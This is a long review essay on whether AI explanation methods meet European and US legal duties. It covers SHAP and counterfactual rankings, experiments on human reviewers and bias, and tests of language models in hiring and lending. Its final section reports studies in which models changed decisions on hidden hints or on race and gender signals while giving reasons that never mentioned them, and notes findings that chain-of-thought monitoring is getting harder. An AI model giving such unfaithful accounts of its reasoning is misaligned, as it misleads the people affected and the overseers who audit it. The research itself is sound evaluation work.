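Lawyers and computer scientists have tried to determine which explanation methods satisfy which legal duties. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examined European and German law on data protection, product safety, liability and the duties of company managers. It found that each field requires different properties and that existing methods fully satisfied none of them. The methods fell short most on correctness and on stating how confident one can be in an explanation. According to *XAI Desiderata* (Němeček, Krutský and colleagues, 2025), the review extended an earlier list of 12 desirable properties to 17.

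In 2026, Sovrano and colleagues tried to rank explanation methods for the AI Act. They rated ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, then read the act to decide which properties each article requires. For Article 86, they concluded that an explanation must include every input that mattered and no others, remain stable when the case changes slightly, and be short. A method's score for the article is the average of its results for faithfulness, robustness and simplicity. Resistance to manipulation is given half weight.

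SHAP ranked first for Article 86, with 5 out of 5 for faithfulness, 4 for robustness and 3 for brevity, an average of 0.80 on a scale up to 1. Anchors came second with 0.68. RuleSHAP, which turns SHAP's results into rules, is third in the published list with 0.67. Applying the same formula to the other ratings also gives 0.67 for DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, and 0.40 for LIME. DiCE lost points because its results vary from run to run, so two identical applicants could receive different letters.

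The scores are less exact than they look. ChatGPT produced the first set of ratings, and the three authors then revised every one using their own judgement. The ranking of the methods did not change when the authors varied the weight of each legal requirement by up to 0.2, but this test did not vary the ratings themselves. The authors present the scores as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance.

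SHAP's perfect mark for faithfulness means only that it leaves out no input that mattered and adds none that didn't. The customers of lenders A, B and C would all receive faithful shares and still not know what to correct. Sovrano and colleagues recommend SHAP as the basis for Article 86, with counterfactuals as a way of presenting the result. But counterfactuals contain information that the shares have lost, so a lender would do better to report both.

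### What the missing reviewer would have added

Some of these limits apply whether or not a person reviews the decision. A loan officer who relays a model's score also has to choose a reference applicant or accept the vendor's choice, and she can't resolve a conflict between SHAP and LIME by examining their explanations more closely. Huang and Grote assume full automation partly because a human decision-maker complicates matters. With an officer involved, the applicant would have to find out both how the model reached its score and what the officer did with it.

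The lack of a human reviewer matters most when the file is wrong or incomplete. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) studies software that helps hospital staff decide which patients can leave intensive care by predicting how long each will need to stay and explaining the prediction. The software never decides by itself. A coordinator can compare the explanation with what she knows about the patient and disregard it if something important is missing. In a solely automated refusal, only the applicant can make that comparison, and only if she receives and understands an explanation.

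Another of Huang and Grote's examples shows how much a person may need to know to challenge a prediction using a counterfactual. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that it would not have done so if he weren't vegan. The model has presumably learned that vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. A doctor might see this immediately. To object by himself, Yaojun would have to know about iron in vegan diets, the link between iron deficiency and fatigue, and the effects of his own illness.

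Firms can prevent some of these errors without explaining their decisions. A counterfactual explanation reveals wrong data only if it mentions the wrong item, so a letter about income would not alert an applicant that another person's missed payments are on her record. Huang and Grote consider it easier and more reliable to show people their record and ask them to confirm it. A lender could do this automatically before every decision and rerun the application if something changes. But if the applicant sends in a contract for a job that starts next month, somebody at the lender has to read it because the form has no field for it.

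## Experiments with people who receive decisions and people who review them

Formal analysis can show what an explanation contains, but researchers need experiments to find out what an applicant does with it and whether a loan officer who reads it would catch a mistake. Most of these experiments have used volunteers and invented decisions.

Studies of people who receive decisions tend to merge three outcomes: whether an applicant is satisfied (she finds a refusal fair or trusts the lender), whether she understands what the software did, and whether she gets a wrong decision changed. For example, a lender might refuse her because of another person's missed payments but send a courteous letter about her income. The letter could satisfy her, and she would then have no reason to challenge the refusal.

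### Reasons make a decision seem fairer

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) measured satisfaction in a sample of 4,250 people that matched the German population by age, gender and education. Each participant read about three decisions by public bodies: an asylum seeker's request to move to another reception centre, a mother's application for a bilingual daycare place, and a student's application for a master's programme. Some participants saw letters with an official's signature, while others read that the decision was fully automated. All participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the procedure from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

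The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. The most basic daycare letter told the mother only that she would not get a place, and the other four each added something. The table gives the average gain in fairness over a letter without reasons, across all three decisions.

| What the daycare letter added | Gain when a human decided | Gain when software decided |
|---|---|---|
| The authority had followed the "applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
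| General criteria, such as the capacity of the centres | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The criteria, and that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| The criteria, and that the centres she chose had no free places | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Participants considered human decisions fairer than automated ones whichever letter they read. But individual reasons raised the fairness ratings of automated decisions more than those of human decisions, narrowing the difference from about 0.5 points to about 0.2. In the university case, the difference almost disappeared. Causal and counterfactual reasons did about equally well overall, though the causal letter scored higher in the daycare case.

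The sentence about "applicable regulations" contains no reason, yet it raised the ratings. When an official had signed the university's letter, ratings were as high with this sentence as with individual reasons, and higher than with the general criteria. Eiband and colleagues found something similar in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), where 30 participants used an app that recommended food and empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. That sample is too small to settle much, but the German experiment makes the result more credible.

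Henning and Langenbach's participants couldn't check whether the daycare centres were full, so their ratings measure how a letter comes across, whether or not it is true. A firm that removes its reviewers could probably recover much of the lost goodwill by sending specific letters, and false letters might work as well as true ones. Participants were also judging a stranger's disappointment, and someone who has just lost a loan or a job may be harder to win over.

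Earlier experiments compared styles of explanation more closely. Binns and colleagues (2018), in *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, tested several styles on decisions such as loans and insurance. The style mattered mainly to people who saw more than one. People who saw only one, as a real applicant normally would, reacted more to the kind of decision. In *Explaining Models* (2019), Dodge and colleagues asked more than 160 online workers to judge a model's fairness, and found that some styles were better at revealing a bias throughout the model and others at revealing unfair treatment in one case.

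This complicates using fairness ratings to measure the quality of explanations. If a model is unfair, a good explanation should lower its fairness rating. An experiment that counts every increase as a success will favour explanations that hide unfairness.

Offering a human reviewer has a similar effect on opinion. In *Governing Algorithmic Decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) gave people short descriptions of public decisions that varied in their importance, their errors and the human's role. Human involvement made automated decisions seem more legitimate, even when they were likely to produce significant errors. A firm can therefore make its decisions seem more legitimate by adding a reviewer, without making them more accurate.

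In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) examined why people want a human to hear their objection. They proposed that applicants see a person as easier to influence than a program, and so expect a better chance of getting the result they want. In their online study, people who wanted more control over their lives also preferred human review more strongly. This preference is weak evidence that human reviewers are more accurate, but it isn't irrational, since a person may be able to weigh facts that the software never used.

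### Legal experts judge four explanations of a refusal

Measuring whether people understand an explanation is harder than measuring whether they like it. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked GDPR specialists to assess explanations of loan refusals. They approached about 30 experts, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

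Each expert acted as a bank's internal legal adviser. The bank's model was trained on German credit data and was right about 81% of the time. All nine experts saw a global SHAP chart, which showed how much each input mattered across all applicants. Each expert also saw two of three local explanations: a SHAP chart for the one applicant, counterfactuals from DiCE, or a pair of rules from LORE. One rule explains the refusal, and the other describes a case that the model would have approved.

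| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Enough to contest the refusal? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly split | No |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | No or unsure | Divided |

State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. Most experts thought even the counterfactuals would be unclear to an average customer, although the GDPR requires information to be intelligible. The experts slightly preferred DiCE as a basis for contesting a refusal, which fits the CJEU's suggestion of counterfactuals in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A bank would still have to turn DiCE's table into plain language. One interviewee called the explanations a good intermediate stage before a final product.

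The experts' comments show how much the three outcomes can differ. One expert thought the DiCE explanation was "great to make a customer happy" because it showed the customer how to improve her chances, but could not see how it would help anyone assess discrimination. Another wrote that customers who received a SHAP chart "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". That is plausible if the chart at least shows the customer which item to ask about.

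Each expert judged explanations for two customers the model had classed as high-risk, one correctly and one wrongly. The experts' answers hardly differed between the two cases. One expert said the same information was necessary in both because what mattered was how the model worked. That view is reasonable for a lawyer checking compliance, but the wrongly refused customer also needs information showing that the model was wrong about her.

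The study had nine respondents, so one or two people could have reversed several entries in the table. The researchers wanted to examine closely how selected experts reason and did not claim to represent the profession. They also assumed that the bank explained its model truthfully. The specialists struggled with standard technical output, much as the lawyers in Górski's research had, but the study does not show whether a customer could have used a better-written version to win her case.

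### From an explanation to a changed decision

An applicant can fully understand why she was refused and still be unable to challenge the decision. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) calls any structural barrier to a meaningful challenge a "contestation failure" and finds that research and regulation concentrate on only one, the applicant's ignorance of the reasons. She may also lack the evidence to dispute those reasons, a body that will hear her, clear standards to argue from, or a remedy if she wins, and a better-worded refusal letter would provide none of these.

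Studies of what people need to contest a decision suggest that few can do it alone. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025) draws on 21 interviews about a public system that looks for illegal holiday rentals. It emphasises the cooperative work involved in challenging a decision and recommends supporting collective as well as individual action. Huang and Grote cite Grote and Paulo's (2025) argument that lay people cannot be expected to have the statistical literacy and subject knowledge needed to interpret an algorithmic explanation correctly.

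In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) therefore designed their software for helpers. They worked with social counsellors over three stages on an interface for understanding and contesting the results of a system that detects welfare fraud. Counsellors can learn what a suspicious explanation looks like because they see many cases, while most applicants see only their own. Huang and Grote's proposal for case workers relies on the same advantage.

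None of these studies followed people from a real refusal to a changed decision. Interviews and design work can identify what people need, but not how often they get a decision changed once they have it. A lender could measure this by randomly sending refused applicants one of two accurate letters and counting how many errors each group gets corrected. Counting complaints alone would mislead, because a reassuring letter could reduce complaints without making any decision more accurate. The lender would also need to check the files for a sample of uncontested refusals.

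### Reviewers and bias

If applicants seldom manage to correct a decision, a firm could have its own staff check the software's results before they go out. Explanations might help those staff notice unfair advice. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an online experiment in which 48 people made parole decisions. Each decided some cases alone, some with AI advice, and some with AI advice plus an explanation based on a formal definition of fairness. Decisions were fairer with the explanations. The researchers varied the order of the three conditions, so practice is unlikely to account for the result. But the participants were volunteers, with no employer and no money at stake.

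Money can change whether people look at an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with an AI that predicted which borrowers would default. When an explanation showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants became more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they still asked for predictions but avoided the explanations.

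They seem to have avoided learning about the discrimination in particular. According to Harvard's D3 research institute, the effect of the bonus almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic information. If a bank pays its credit officers by loan performance and lets them open an explanation with a click, they may therefore rarely do so.

In a second experiment, which involved no conflict over fairness, Chan found that participants still undervalued explanations. One case was a loan that the AI labelled "high risk", possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. A credit officer might know that the applicant spent those two years caring for a parent, but she can use that knowledge properly only if she learns that the gap lowered the score. Chan's participants did not anticipate how an explanation could combine with what they already knew.

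The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested reviewers who could not avoid the explanation. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants solved as many sums as they could in five minutes, as a stand-in for work. They also received a loan of 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

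The researchers then trained software to predict each applicant's performance from personal details. The version they called "generic" used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third had the fair software and a third had the generic software. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The screen showed each input's influence as plus and minus signs derived from LIME. With the generic software, a professional could see that a man got pluses for his gender and a woman got minuses. The instructions also warned that relying on this version could lead to discrimination.

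The warning and the visible bias did not change how often the professionals followed the software. They were as likely to take advice from the generic version as from the fair one. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared among those who used the fair software, while those who used the generic software favoured men. The generic software also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair software did not remove bias by nationality.

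Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias, the tendency to accept its output too readily. The results support this, because even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Yet the advice, though often ignored, still reversed the direction of gender discrimination. A firm therefore can't conclude from frequent overrides that its staff are correcting the software's bias.

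The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, about as strongly with the software as without it. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, they saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer instructions on when to override a recommendation, and complained that nobody told them whether their past decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission, summarised the result by saying that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

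Of the participants in these experiments, these most resemble a firm's ordinary staff, and both sides could gain or lose real money. But the amounts were small. The human resources professionals earned about six euros on average, and the bankers 4.40 euros. Solving arithmetic problems is also a poor substitute for doing a job, and no real applicant missed out on a job. The results are better evidence of how biased advice affects professionals than of how much discrimination a particular bank would produce.

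### Reviewers and errors

Bias shows up across many decisions, but a reviewer might still be good at spotting a single absurd result. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 online participants, that tested whether a transparent model makes this easier. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its prediction. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat. Everyone saw the same facts about each flat and, except for one unusual flat, the same prediction, so only the presentation differed.

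Transparency helped people understand the model. Those who saw the formula with two facts were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely. For ordinary flats, people who had a model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model.

The researchers then showed participants a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. The formula could have helped them spot the mistake, but the extra figures apparently distracted them from how unusual the flat was.

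A second experiment with lower prices gave much the same result. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of transparency disappeared. In the fourth, the disadvantage returned for those who saw the formula without a warning. A warning that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms improved people's corrections and largely removed the difference between the two groups.

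Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking reviewers for their own judgement first and using a separate model to flag unusual cases. Both are practical for a lender, though the experiment tested the flag under favourable conditions. The researchers had chosen the strange flats, so they knew when to display the message. A lender's software can flag an unusual combination of income and debts, but it may not flag another person's missed payments in an applicant's file, because they can look ordinary.

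The participants were lay people who received a fixed payment of $1 to $2.50, so careless answers did not reduce their pay. Credit officers have more training and more to lose, but experience does not reliably solve the problem. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters at the job site Jobindex, cites earlier evidence that recruiters can "fall asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better.

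Repetition doesn't necessarily teach people to distrust bad advice either. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. A firm can't assume that a new reviewer will discover the software's weaknesses on the job, especially if nobody tells her which of her decisions were wrong.

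### Green's objection and the best reply

Ben Green considers laws that rely on human oversight harmful. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable, give officials a false sense of security, and let vendors and agencies escape responsibility for the harm. In Waldman and Martin's vignettes, human involvement also made decisions seem more legitimate without removing the errors.

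Green would shift the burden of proof to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could adopt the system. Firms have no equivalent of democratic approval, but a regulator could ask a lender for evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives the best reply, accepting much of the evidence but disputing the general conclusion. It calls the research results mixed and asks when oversight works. It argues that overseers need enough power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. On this account, the failures in the experiments had different causes. Chan's participants could have obtained the relevant information but did not want it, while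 the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, so more training in statistics would not have helped either group.

Green's own article mentions that staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the software's wrong risk scores. Unlike the participants in most of the experiments, they were trained people doing their real jobs. Their success weakens any claim that people can never oversee software, but a firm that has not tested its own reviewers cannot assume they would do as well.

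Dividing the work differently between software and people may also help. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes systems that pass a case to a person only when more than one answer remains plausible, and then let the person choose only among those answers. On some tasks, this made the joint decisions more accurate. A lender could let software decide the clear applications and send the doubtful ones to an officer. However, the officer would still not see applications where wrong data had made the software confident.

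Both sides agree that the value of oversight depends on evidence, which is difficult to collect where nobody knows the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes this point about hiring. Showing that software unduly influenced a reviewer requires knowing what the reviewer should have decided without that influence, and EU discrimination law leaves much of that to context and judicial intuition. It is easier to test whether reviewers catch factual errors. A lender, for example, can insert wrong incomes into practice files and count how many its reviewers find.

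An experiment that measures how many wrong decisions reviewers correct also has to count the correct decisions they reverse. Suppose that software refuses 1,000 applicants and that 50 of these refusals are wrong. A reviewer who checks them all catches 60% of the wrong refusals but also reverses 5% of the correct ones. She fixes 30 mistakes and makes about 48 new ones, which raises the number of wrong decisions from 50 to about 68.

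The same reviewer can be useful if she sees only the cases of people who object. The GDPR provides for this kind of human review on request, but none of these experiments tested it. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants object, 30 of them with good reason. At the same rates, the reviewer fixes 18 mistakes and makes three or four new ones, which leaves about 36 wrong decisions. But if a reassuring letter persuades 20 of those 30 people not to object, she fixes only six mistakes, and about 48 wrong decisions remain.

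## Tests of the reasons language models give

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is software that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time. An employer can give one a job advertisement and a résumé and ask whether to interview the candidate. The model can also write the rejection letter, which will read well whether or not its reasons are true. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, specific reasons made automated refusals seem fairer to participants, who, much like rejected candidates, had no way to check those reasons.

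### What changes when a language model decides

A scorecard has a fixed list of factors, which the lender knows before anyone applies. A language model reads free text, and anything in it may affect the answer, including a hobby, a former employer's name or the order of the paragraphs. Methods such as SHAP need a list of inputs, so someone must first decide which parts of a résumé to treat as separate inputs.

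A model's judgment can also depend on whether it is asked for a score or a yes-or-no decision. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs in India. They removed the evidence of three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. One model, MiniMax-M3, lowered the résumé's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but shortlisted the weaker version every time when asked for a yes-or-no decision.

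When the researchers showed two résumés together, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second. Two of the models picked it less than half the time if it came first. A candidate rejected because of the order will presumably get a letter that gives her experience as the reason. The problem also occurs outside hiring. Roy and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and triage decisions, in which the effects of ties and order preferences were comparable to the demographic effects that the audit was designed to measure.

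The same résumé can also get different answers on different runs, because models usually choose each piece of text partly at random. Deployers can turn this randomness down, but that may not remove all the variation. Roy and colleagues used the lowest setting and still ran every résumé 20 times.

Decisions are harder to explain when they come from an agent, a language model that can take steps before it answers, such as searching records, opening web pages or running other programs. The decision may depend on a page the agent opened, so the application may not contain everything that influenced the result. A firm can't reconstruct such a decision unless it has logged each step.

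### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. These steps can influence the decision because everything the model has written becomes part of the input for what it writes next. An explanation that the firm requests afterwards can't influence the decision, which has already been made. In résumé screening, for example, the model receives the résumé, its own answer and a new question, and it writes a text that fits all three without retrieving what caused the answer.

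Reasoning written before the answer is better evidence, but it isn't a complete record either. The model still processes the whole résumé as it writes, so a detail can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

The deployer may not have the full text of the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of vendors' documentation as of May 2026, reports that OpenAI gave its customers only summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary written by a model, but for some of its models the default was to leave the reasoning out. An employer that keeps only a summary may be missing the part of the reasoning that a rejected candidate needs.

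### Changing one fact at a time

In the standard test of faithfulness, the tester changes one input that should not matter, then checks whether the decision changes and whether the stated reasons mention that input. If the decision changes but the reasons don't mention the input, the reasons are incomplete.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a hiring example from a 2025 study by Matton and colleagues. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had to say which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was 54, highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was 26, enjoyed helping people and had excellent problem-solving skills. The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. The example reports percentages from 100 trials.

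| | A is a man, B is a woman | A is a woman, B is a man |
|---|---|---|
| Model chose A | 26% | 70% |
| Model chose B | 74% | 30% |
| Explanations that cited traits or skills | 85% | 83% |
| Explanations that cited age | 62% | 72% |
| Explanations that cited gender | 0% | 0% |

Swapping the candidates' genders raised A's chances by 44 percentage points, yet no explanation mentioned gender. Instead, the reasons changed with the result. The reason given in one explanation for choosing B, when B was the woman, was that only her description mentioned problem-solving, while another explanation justified choosing A, when A was the woman, by the life and work experience that a 54-year-old probably has. Each explanation is plausible by itself, so a candidate who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it.

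Luo and colleagues call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. GPT-3.5's explanations were incomplete. A tester would have to change the candidates' ages and skills as well to find out whether the explanations were also unsound.

Running each version once would not have been enough to show whether gender affected the choice. At these rates, the same candidate would win both runs about 40% of the time (0.26 × 0.70 + 0.74 × 0.30), and gender would appear not to matter. Two runs of the unchanged first version would produce different winners about 38% of the time (2 × 0.26 × 0.74), so a single changed answer would not prove that gender mattered.

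*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own answers, also warns against treating a single run as definitive. It considers existing tests of faithfulness unsuitable for these explanations, partly because models react to small changes in wording. A résumé edit that looks minor to a person may have a larger effect on the model. This seems a better reason to add controls than to give up on swaps. A tester can compare the effect of changing an applicant's gender with the effect of rewording a sentence that carries no information.

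### From planted hints to job applications

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models sometimes relied on social stereotypes without mentioning them in their chain of thought. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. The researchers added hints to the questions and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it.

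Luo and colleagues repeated the hint test on two small models from 2026. In one example, the user asked whether a sentence about baseball was plausible and added that they liked the answer "implausible". The researchers counted how often the model's explanation mentioned such a remark when it had changed the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, adjusted for answers that change by chance, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.23 and Gemma-4-12B scored 0.12.

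In another test, the models were told to ignore the user's opinion, and the scores fell to 0.02 and 0. The instruction may have reduced how often the hints influenced answers, but when a hint still did, the models almost never disclosed it. So if an employer tells its model to disregard gender, the model's failure to mention gender doesn't prove that it followed the instruction.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models on hiring decisions. They gave real résumés to models such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash and varied the names to signal race and gender. Every prompt told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the groups had nearly equal interview rates. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and published description of its culture,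 or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

Asking the models for reasoning had an unpredictable effect on racial gaps. When the three commercial models answered only yes or no, details about Meta produced gaps of 6% to 9%. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason in writing first, but returned when the researchers added the top-10% instruction.

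Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no justification that mentioned race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it invited Black and female candidates 10% to 11% more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the demographic signal, but the reasoning never mentioned it. A White man whom the model rejected would have read an explanation about his skills instead. A few of the 63 changes could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the overall gap.

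These models are no longer current, and the experiment left out the detailed job descriptions that real screening uses. The newer models that Roy and colleagues tested did better on average. Surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected castes and tribes made no significant difference to scores or shortlisting overall. But when the researchers removed some required qualifications from a résumé, its score could still vary sharply with the surname. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same weakened résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Nemotron-3-Ultra gave another weakened résumé 78 points under the name Sneha Yadav and 55 under Sneha Jha.

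Roy and colleagues picked these pairs out afterwards, and the gaps run in both directions, so they may reflect instability more than prejudice, though that doesn't help the candidate. The researchers also calculated the cut-off score that best reproduced each model's yes-or-no decisions, which was 73 for GPT-OSS-120B and 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra. At those cut-offs, one name in each pair would pass and the other would fail. An audit that compares groups, for instance by their impact ratio, could miss these differences.

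*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations help other models predict what it will do in a related case. About 7% of the explanations from leading models were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor that relied on them got the next answer wrong. For two very small models, the figure was about 15%.

In one of the misleading cases, GPT-5.2 faced a driving dilemma in which doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to do nothing and cited a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. It chose to swerve when the genders were reversed.

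Luo and colleagues got the opposite result in a similar prediction test. Their predictor did worse with the original explanations than without them, but they had selected questions on which a hint had changed the answer. The two results suggest that explanations are often informative in ordinary cases but fail when something hidden influenced the decision, which is when a rejected candidate most needs a true account.

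OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### Checking the model from outside

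A firm can run a case again instead of relying on the model's explanation. If some runs refuse the applicant and others approve, the result depended partly on chance, as it does when a lender retrains its model 100 times and the decisions differ. But repetition does not show whether the stated reason is correct, and a model with a consistent bias will refuse the same applicant every time.

An employer can test a stated reason by rerunning the case with one fact changed. If a rejection letter cites a two-year gap in employment, the employer can fill the gap and see whether the refusals stop. It can also change facts the letter doesn't mention, but a résumé contains more of these than anyone can test, and some are proxies for others. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to résumés without names. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are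 historically Black institutions, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. An employer that tested only names would have missed this preference.

Luo and colleagues propose changing the decision to fit the explanation. A second model lists the facts in the case and removes those that the first model's explanation did not credit. The first model then answers again from the shortened case, and this answer replaces the original. In the nursing example, the second model would remove gender before the final choice. On the questions with hints, the correlation between how much each element influenced the answer and how often the explanation credited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for the other.

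The method depends on the second model finding every relevant fact, and it doesn't deal with reasons that the first model made up. It could also harm a candidate. If a certificate counted in her favour but the explanation didn't mention it, the final decision would ignore the certificate.

Interpretability tools look inside the model instead. Karvonen and Marks recorded a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, for texts that signalled different races or genders. The difference between the two groups' averages gives a direction, u, in the space of those numbers. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations v to the midpoint b between the groups along that direction:

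v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Neutralising a trait inside the models reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%, including the gaps caused by college names. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. But a firm needs access to a model's internals, which customers of closed commercial models do not have, and must know in advance which trait to neutralise. The method makes the decision fairer but does not give the candidate an explanation.

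### Keeping the deciding rule outside the model

A firm can avoid much of the problem by not letting the language model decide. In one of Roy and colleagues' designs, the model only labels each qualification as present, absent or unclear, and a fixed rule can then determine who advances. The employer can state that rule exactly. A rejected candidate would learn, for example, that the job requires SQL, a database language, and that the software found no evidence of it in her résumé, which she can check.

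Labelling is now the weak point. All four models reliably noticed when the researchers added preferred qualifications. When the researchers removed required ones, detection rates ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Missing a removal lets an unqualified candidate through, which is unfair to the other candidates but gives nobody a false reason for rejection. An employer should also count the opposite error, overlooking a qualification the candidate has, and could require the model to quote the passage behind each label.

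Even when a decision follows a fixed rule, it matters who writes the refusal letter. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested 20 language models on explaining refusals made by exact rules, including US rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. A model given the rules and the application mentioned only the assets. The family could reduce its assets, apply again and be refused because of the home.

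An explanation can be true and pass ordinary checks without helping the person affected change the result. Arunkumar V asked three language models to judge explanations, and they rated 84% to 89% of them as correct or nearly so. These ratings were only slightly better than guessing at identifying which explanations would let the person change the result. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best model distinguished the two kinds almost perfectly. A firm that checks a sample of its letters for quality should therefore ask that question.

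When a refusal had several grounds, the leading commercial models cited facts that, if changed, could reverse it in 92% to 99% of cases. The smallest models did so in 23% to 70%. With four or more independent grounds, the leading models averaged 84%. This measure is lenient because it counts an explanation as successful if any change to the cited facts would reverse the refusal, even a change the explanation never suggests. When three small models had to specify what the person should change, following their advice exactly reversed the refusal only 17% to 21% of the time.

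All the weaker models improved when told to name every rule that caused the refusal. Computing the full list of grounds from the rule itself, and having the model only put it into words, raised the three small models' average to 95%. Withholding the rules lowered scores, in one strong model's case from 97% to 58%. A lender that pastes a refusal into a chatbot and asks for a polite letter is withholding the rules in the same way. A letter that omits a main ground would probably break the US duty to disclose every principal reason.

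### Whether a self-written reason meets the legal standard

Under the CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a firm must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. The reason a language model gives for its own decision is only a claim about what the model applied. The claim may well be true, but the firm cannot tell from the text, and GPT-3.5's explanations to the two nurses would have looked equally good to a regulator. Such a reason should not satisfy the standard without further evidence.

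A firm can test a language model's reason at little cost by changing one line in the file and having the model decide 50 more times, with no memory of its earlier decisions. It cannot do this with a loan officer, so it has less excuse for sending out a model's reason untested. A firm might reply that loan officers rationalise too and that the law accepts their reasons, but that comparison is fair only up to a point.

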